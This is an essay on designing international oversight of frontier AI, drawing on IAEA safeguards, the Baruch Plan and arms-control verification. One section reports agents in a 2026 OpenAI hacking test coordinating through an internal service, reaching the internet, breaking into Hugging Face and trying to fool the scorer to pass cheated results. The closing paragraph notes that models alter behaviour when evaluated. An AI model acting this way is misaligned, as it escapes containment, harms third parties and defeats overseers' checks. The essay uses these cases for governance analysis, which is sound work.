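# International oversight of frontier AI: lessons from the IAEA, arms control and professional oaths

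## What international oversight of AI is meant to do

International oversight of frontier AI means rules that states agree on for the most capable AI systems, and a way to check that companies and governments follow them. No such arrangement exists yet. Public institutes in Britain and the United States test new models under voluntary agreements with the large developers, but no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, as Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Program, pointed out in July 2026. People who want international oversight usually cite an older model, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA dates from 1957, and its inspectors check that nuclear material in civilian plants does not end up in bombs. Others cite the arms control treaties of the Cold War, the ban on biological weapons, or the physician's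 oath.

### Models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It can write software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself as an "agent". Some definitions use the term for models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety, including the one that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) adopts from an earlier paper.

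Engineers set up such a model as a network with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights, rather than writing it line by line. A training procedure then adjusts the weights, using a vast body of text, code and practice tasks, until the output is good. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because they can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the running time, whereas nobody quite knows what a model can do until it exists. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is only a stand-in for a threshold based on ability, since two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

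A trained AI model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Stealing a copy leaves the owner's file unchanged, whereas stolen uranium is missing from the owner's stock. Hatz notes that even researchers who favour controlling the hardware concede that nuclear history offers no direct parallel.

The hardware is easier to oversee. Training frontier models takes very large numbers of specialised AI chips, housed in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. Many proposals start with the chips because they are physical objects that few firms can make, although they emit no radiation and so are harder to detect than fissile material. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), an account of the July 2026 report by the UN's new scientific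 panel on AI. Accascina identifies the United States and China as the two places where frontier development happens.

### Risks that cross borders

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Altman said that AI could make decisions people no longer understand or control, and Amodei warned that people could lose control of AI and that it could be used to develop biological weapons. The Council also discussed cyberattacks that AI systems carry out on their own. Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the same meeting that the threat crosses national borders.

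The case for international rules rests on that last point. An agent that escapes its operator can attack a server on any continent, a pathogen needs no visa, and a national law binds only the developers within its reach. Racing between states makes all of this worse, because a government that slows its own laboratories may simply hand the lead to a rival. Hatz describes a formal model of such races by Stafford and colleagues with an awkward result: spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in that model. (Most scholars in her survey nonetheless avoid calling the whole competition an "arms race", since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.)

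The likelihood of each of these harms is still disputed. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports that the UN panel found no guarantee that increasingly capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. This finding is careful but weak, because the same could be said of many technologies. The speakers at the Council could point to a recent event when they discussed loss of control and cyberattack, but their warnings about biological weapons were forecasts.

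### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The company had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. They used a shared internal service for installing software to leave each other messages, and then to reach the internet.

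OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study AI risk. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first said publicly, on 21 July, that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that flags they had already obtained by cheating would pass. OpenAI later said that the scorer it was using did not make the check the agents were trying to get round, so breaking into another company did not improve their score.

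The dates of this incident matter more for designing oversight than the hacking does. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how far this had gone. Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. An international inspector would start with fewer advantages than OpenAI, which had its own logs, its own security team and every legal right to look, but still took more than a week to recognise its own models in the break-in.

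OpenAI invited the three outside researchers in. They spent six days in total on its premises, mostly examining the events of 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. The researchers took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it probably is one, but it depended on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

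The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. This matters for the rules that governments have since proposed, because a law that requires testing before release would not have applied to it.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. By September, the incident had come up at the United Nations.

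### Five working parts

Any oversight regime needs a rule, a reason for states to join, a way to detect violations, a response to them, and people who carry the rule out. Proposals for AI often cover one of these well and leave out the rest. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for verifiable "red lines" on AI with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* (2025) pointed out that they did not say what the red lines should be. About five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

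Each of the older regimes appeals to people who see a different gap in AI oversight. Those who invoke the IAEA mostly want its inspectors for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. The IAEA's form of verification is called safeguards, and consists of accounting for, monitoring and inspecting nuclear material in civilian use. In return for accepting safeguards, states can expect access to peaceful nuclear technology. This gives them a reason to join, which most AI proposals lack.

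Arms control offers rivals who distrust each other a way to check on each other without a strong agency between them. They count each other's weapons by satellite and on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a simple rule, a ban on the whole class of weapon, but it has no inspectorate, so in debates about AI it serves at least as much as a warning as a model. The physician's oath applies to individuals. A similar oath or a licence would give laboratory staff a duty to act on breaches, which they are likely to see before any inspector does. At OpenAI, for example, staff saw the message board about six weeks before the break-in.

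None of the four helps much with responding to broken commitments. The IAEA can refer a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its commitments, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

### Who has called for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI raised the idea of an international authority for AI at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* (2023), and set it out in writing on 22 May 2023. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance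 with safety standards and restrict deployment. Under the proposal, tracking compute and energy use would make this oversight workable.

The three also argued that companies and open-source projects should stay free to build models well below the threshold without licences or audits, and that individual countries, rather than the agency, should decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law. The post describes the rule and the detection in fair detail, but it doesn't explain why a state with a lead would submit to the authority or what would happen if one refused.

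Critics quickly looked at the IAEA's record. The business news site Quartz noted that North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors and left, and that in 2019 the agency's head had complained of budget cuts and trouble keeping up with inspections.

Altman returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. In 2023 he and his co-authors had thought it conceivable that AI would pass expert level in most fields within ten years. He now said early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting that the world may need something like an IAEA for international coordination, and especially one able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. The reported remarks do not mention the inspections and audits discussed in 2023, and they emphasise speed, which the IAEA is not known for.

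Heads of government took up the comparison with the IAEA after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The statement doesn't mention the IAEA, but Støre made the comparison himself, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN but wanted to keep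 other options open, as reported in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (2026).

The call's weakness is its signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two countries hold about nine-tenths of the relevant compute, and if Accascina is right about where frontier development happens, neither signed. An inspectorate set up by the signatories would therefore have little to inspect in their own countries. At the Security Council two days later, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any global regulatory body and proposed that governments build their own expertise and share best practice.

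Accascina answers this with a historical precedent. In 1953 nuclear capability also lay with two rival powers that seemed unlikely to agree on anything. Four years later the IAEA was at work, because both had concluded that they were better off seeing into each other's programmes. The precedent is somewhat encouraging, but the agency's inspectors went into civilian plants, whereas a body for frontier AI would have to enter the leading laboratories of the two strongest powers from the start.

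Later calls for oversight have proposed different designs. In a letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. They also argued that frontier models should at first have no connection to outside networks. Their request is narrower than the leaders' statement and fits the July intrusion better, because it covers models still being tested. Speaking in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states for an AI risk management framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

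### What researchers do with the nuclear analogy

Scholars have been comparing AI with nuclear technology for about a decade, and Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed their work. She searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports, and selected 43 English-language works that use a nuclear case or theory to draw lessons for AI governance. They fall into four groups: studies of the early atomic years, of strategy between rival powers, of international institutions and agreements, and of domestic safety regulation.

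The IAEA comes up constantly in the third group, and most analyses that discuss it also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is diffuse and changes quickly, whereas nuclear material stays in place and can be weighed. AI may also develop faster than any institution that has to negotiate its procedures can adapt, and private companies lead the work, as governments did with nuclear technology in the 1940s. Governments broadly agreed on what they feared after Hiroshima, but they have no such agreement about AI. The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened after the review, tests this last objection. It alarmed many governments but killed nobody, and the American position at the Security Council suggests that it has not produced the kind of agreement that followed Hiroshima.

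Baker, who studied successes and failures in verifying nuclear treaties, argues that verification for AI could be made no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that it focuses on chips and the technical methods are ready in time. Others would combine functions from several bodies, including those that deal with civil aviation and climate science, rather than copy a single agency.

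Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. One use is as a source of vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The analogy also provides failures to learn from. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, collapsed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American superiority. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to see an AI scheme that freezes one country's lead in the same way. Finally, the history makes bold proposals more respectable, because serious people once discussed giving an international body a monopoly over the most dangerous technology of their time.

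This is a fair defence of the analogy as a tool for thinking, but a weaker one of building the agency. The sample also leans in the analogy's favour, because the review included only works that set out to draw insights from the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI. A work that briefly rejected the whole comparison would probably not be among the 43. Hatz cites such critics, many of them in magazines and newspapers, but as background. She also repeats a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts at international control after 1945, that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test which of its lessons reflect luck.

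## How the IAEA gained access and how its inspectors detect diversion

### The plans of 1946

The most detailed American plan of the 1940s for putting nuclear technology under international control did not rely on inspectors alone, because its authors did not think inspection would be enough. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes authorised a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee passed the work to a group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who finished in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the result. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for bomb material, and would have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. States could keep power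 stations and research, under licence and inspection. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. (No such fuel is possible, but people at the time believed it was.)

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also planned for the scheme's collapse. The authority would spread its reactors and factories across many countries in a strategic balance, so that no single state would be left with all of them. A similar scheme for AI would have to move many of the world's largest data centres out of the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

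Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version left mining and refining to private industry. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have walked away having lost little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

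The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Domestic law would set the penalties, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In the final vote that December, ten members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. By then both sides were using the talks mostly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

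Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each probably enough to produce the failure. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered little because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The order of the steps looks like a more serious problem. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first, which was secrecy for the Soviet Union and the bomb for the United States. An AI treaty that began with a full census of chips and data centres would have the same defect if one side had much more to hide.

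### The bargain that states accepted

The IAEA grew out of a more modest idea, Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in December 1953. It offered states help with civilian nuclear plants in return for assurances, rather than taking dangerous plants away from them. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts today's safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. That is fair for verification, but international ownership, which Oppenheimer's group had thought essential, was dropped.

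The IAEA's 1957 Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose (quoted in Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The second duty covered only what the agency itself supplied or supervised. Its first safeguards rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

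The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, made IAEA safeguards a general requirement. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which draws on work by Klein and Patrick, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the states that have them promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that comply with IAEA safeguards. The treaty exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967, from the ban on having weapons.

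The five nuclear-weapon states are also exempt from full inspection. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but these five were under "voluntary offer" agreements, which cover only selected facilities. The agency concluded that the material in those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.

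This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the treaty for AI, because the United States and China, the two leaders in frontier AI, are among the five nuclear-weapon states. A faithful copy would put the heaviest inspection on countries with no frontier laboratory and let the United States and China choose which of their data centres to open to inspectors. That arrangement made sense in 1970, when the aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But the dangers that people now discuss, such as a model that escapes during testing, can start in the leading laboratories themselves.

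### What an AI bargain could offer

Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade states to join an International AI Agency, which would have the same double task as the IAEA. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. These exports would be easier to restrict than nuclear ones because fewer companies are involved. By Belfield's count, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The proposal assumes, as he acknowledges, that progress will keep requiring ever larger training runs. If better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or developers learned to spread training over many small sites, a country could do without the imported chips and refuse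 inspections.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the IAEA has no export controls of its own. Governments apply them and coordinate through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency would likewise depend on chip-exporting states, above all the United States, to withhold chips. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips. It would then control the reward, which is access to chips, while being one of the two parties most in need of inspection.

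Countries could also be offered access to AI models in return for accepting inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests studying the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Programme, through which members in good standing receive nuclear technology, material and training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed body for development and access that would resemble the nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose normal supply fails. Models that a company runs on its own computers suit this purpose rather well, since the company can cut off a country that breaks the rules. Giving a country a copy of the weights would work badly because nobody could take it back.

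Money could also be shared. Belfield mentions a French recommendation for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, while projecting that a frontier training run in 2030 could need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A fund that small might pay for useful applications in poorer countries, roughly as Atoms for Peace did, but it would not bring them near the frontier.

None of this gives the United States or China much, as both already have chips and models. What they could plausibly gain is knowledge of what the other is doing. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difficulty in getting leading states to accept limits. A state that can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. Nobody can yet see a similar point at which further advances in AI would add little, so a leading state may think that it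 gives something up with every restriction. AI is also already a large industry, whereas the economic value of nuclear power was still unclear in the 1940s. Access is therefore a stronger inducement for countries that lack AI, but countries that have it would give up more by agreeing to restraint.

### Declarations and the material balance

Once a state has let them in, IAEA inspectors start with the state's own records. A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and declares all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022, full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it doesn't cover ore at a mine. The state also gives the agency the design of every facility, and reports a new one as soon as it decides to build it. Agency staff use the design to divide the plant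 into "material balance areas" and choose the points where they can measure what enters and leaves. The operator lists the nuclear material in each area by type, quantity, form and location.

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, a division that Baker and colleagues borrow for AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Correctness is mainly a matter of bookkeeping, and the central quantity is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

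MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, sends out 7,900 kg and measures 590 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg left, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg. Either someone has taken 10 kg, or it is stuck in the pipes, or one of the measurements was slightly off. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies the MUF should be zero, because people can count the assemblies, but a plant that handles powders and liquids almost never gets zero.

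Whether 10 kg matters depends on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This quantity allows for manufacturing losses, so it differs from a critical mass. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, and it uses these conversion times when deciding how often to check. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding timeliness goals.

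| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detect diversion within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days (metal), 1–3 weeks (oxide) | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more U-235) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days (metal), 1–3 weeks (oxide) | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
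| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

(U-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises the share.)

The IAEA's detection goals are less strict than they appear. Inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time a state needs to turn the material into weapon components, according to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from an American non-proliferation think tank. Yet the goal for separated plutonium is a month, and a state with a workshop ready could finish the components in ten days. Inspectors who took the full month would then be too late to stop the state from making them, though still in time to tell other governments.

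### How much plutonium can go missing

Large plants that handle plutonium in bulk are where the accounting comes under most strain. Take one that processes 8,000 kg a year, about the size of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, and assume that the operator's measurements are good to 1%. The standard deviation of the MUF is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. (This puts all the error into a single figure for throughput. A real plant has many separate errors, some random and some that push the same way every time.)

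Now let the inspector accept false alarms 5% of the time. If nobody has taken anything, the MUF varies around zero, and it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations by chance in 5% of years. The inspector therefore sets the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. A thief who took exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of setting it off. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm:

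Detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. In practice, the test cannot detect the theft of a single significant quantity (8 kg, one bomb's worth) over the year, because the probability of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing had been taken.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses the same formula. He cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT, which put the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg for yearly stocktaking. The IAEA once used this formula to set an "accountancy verification goal", meaning what accountancy could realistically achieve at a given plant. The criteria it issued in 1991 no longer included the term. Some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

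Better instruments help, but the total error would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg a year at this plant with the same confidence. Taking stock every month helps more with a sudden theft, because each period then covers only a twelfth of the throughput. The detectable loss falls to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. A thief who took less than a kilogram a month would stay well below that. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and inspectors have to look for a trend over many balances to find it.

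The cases Lyman collects had innocent explanations, as far as anyone knows, but took a long time to resolve. At a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

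Japan admitted in 2003 that 206 kg less plutonium had been found at the nearby reprocessing plant over a quarter of a century than the shippers' estimates implied. A few months later it attributed 147 kg to radioactive decay and to plutonium left in waste and in the fuel's metal casings, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the waste figures so precisely.

The Thorp plant at Sellafield in England had what its operator described as the most advanced accounting in the world. In 2005, a broken pipe there was found to have leaked about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor over several months. The accounting staff noticed a problem before any safety alarm sounded, but it took them eight months. Euratom, the European inspectorate, inspected Thorp and had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA.

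The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reached a similar conclusion nine years after Lyman. Both come from people who want fewer such plants, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. Belfield, by contrast, says that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at setting standards and catching non-compliance. These views can be reconciled because accounting is weak at a handful of plants that process bomb-usable material in bulk, and most states under safeguards have no such plant.

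### Seals, cameras and sampling

Because the balance is imprecise, the IAEA also tries to verify that material has stayed where it was last measured. Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and doors, and if a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record any movement between visits. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also mentions machines that count and measure material with no inspector present.

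The glossary lists the tricks that all this has to defeat. An operator can falsify records, by understating what arrived or overstating what left. It can swap fuel for dummies, borrow material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, tamper with the cameras, or simply get in the inspectors' way. Counting alone would miss the dummies, so inspectors pick some items at random and test what is in them. The standard formula for how many to pick is

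n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

where N is the number of items, d the number that the operator has falsified, and b the chance the inspector accepts of missing all of them. The reasoning is short. If the inspector tests a share n/N of the items, each falsified item escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. It assumes that a test always recognises a falsified item.

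If a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, an operator has to empty four cans to get 8 kg. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of testing at least one of those four must test 264 cans, more than half the store. For a 50% chance, the inspector must test 80. If each can held only 200 g, the operator would have to empty 40 of them, and the inspector would need only 37 tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Diversion is therefore much easier to detect when the items are small, and the same formula would apply to chips in a data centre.

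The inspector doesn't know d, so it is calculated by dividing the significant quantity by the contents of one item. The calculation therefore depends on first deciding how large a violation matters. Physics gives at least a rough answer for plutonium, but for AI somebody would have to choose how many chips make a dangerous cluster, and the right number would change as chips and algorithms improved.

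When inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency first asks the state to explain. It can request more information or repeat the measurements, sometimes with part of the plant shut down for a recount. Baker notes that it can also request a special inspection, which gives inspectors more access than they normally have. Inspectors cannot force their way in if the state refuses.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

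The methods described so far check only material that a state has declared. Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material there. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors returned with far wider powers under a Security Council resolution and found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it used electromagnetic separation, a method from the Manhattan Project that most experts thought nobody would use again. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

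So Iraq's accounts could be correct but still omit what mattered most. The IAEA's agreements had always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but its inspectors had concentrated on declared material at declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority from each state, and for these it adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997.

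A state with an Additional Protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, material that had been exempt from safeguards, and what happens to certain wastes. Inspectors also gain access to places outside the declared plants, where environmental swabs are especially useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the dust. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles, and the mix of isotopes in a few of them can show enrichment beyond the level the state declared. Removing every trace from a building is very hard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the combination of swabs, satellite images, cameras, inspections and accounting with making cheating detectable in practice, and cites Iran and North Korea. An AI training run leaves no comparable particles, and the chips it used can return to ordinary work afterwards.

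The agency's analysts now also map the plausible routes by which each state could acquire one significant quantity of material for a bomb. A state might, for example, take used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and convert the recovered plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysts then place checks along the routes. They don't judge whether the state intends to take any of them, so the agency avoids a dispute over intent that it would struggle to win.

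In return for accepting the extra scrutiny, a state with a protocol can receive less routine checking at certain facilities. The IAEA must first draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, which it can do if it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion about a state in 1999. States can decline to sign a protocol. In an undated article from about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with one in force, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Lyman reports that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not ensure the discovery of every hidden activity.

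The Additional Protocol came forty years after the Statute and six years after the discoveries in Iraq. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this slowness among the main limits of the nuclear analogy. Belfield expects that building similar institutions for AI may take years or decades. An AI agency that checked only declared data centres for its first few decades would probably repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq.

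### Krawec's assessment of 24 IAEA tools

Krawec examines the IAEA's tools one by one, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" concern the agency as a whole. She takes no position on whether the world needs such an agency. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each, both for chips and for model development. She then asks how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it would require several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. She discusses three tools in detail, rating one high, one medium and one low for feasibility.

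Krawec's favourite IAEA tool is the Open Source Information System, a database that searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media for items relevant to safeguards. It updates twice a day and tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. An analyst then confirms or discards the items, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public version for AI without needing anyone's permission, with tags for companies, models and hardware. She accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

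The IAEA's Voluntary Reporting Scheme gets a medium rating. States use it to send the agency more information than the rules require, such as extra trade data, or to report more often. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec would like them to add incidents, known misuse, participation in outside audits and the specific results of "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such reporting depends on companies' willingness, though she suggests the threat of legislation might increase it.

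Krawec gives a low rating to the physical inventory listing, the itemised account of nuclear material used to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF). The AI version would be a confidential report on all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking and cooling. She calls the idea sound but objects that it needs a central body with the power to demand such reports, and none exists. Operators presumably know what hardware they have, so compiling the list should be easier than setting up that body.

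Her ratings therefore measure how soon someone could start using a tool, not how much it would reveal. A database of public sources, for example, would have contained nothing about the July intrusion at Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced it. A voluntary report could have come earlier, since OpenAI staff had noticed the first signs in late May, but only if OpenAI had understood them and chosen to tell anyone. In nuclear safeguards, both tools supplement accounts that states must provide. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing what states report, what inspectors find and what is publicly known, and she recommends the same overlap of sources for AI.

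Even a compulsory inventory would cover only the hardware. To learn what a model can do, inspectors would have to test it, but recent AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The IAEA has never had to develop a test that deals with this problem, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

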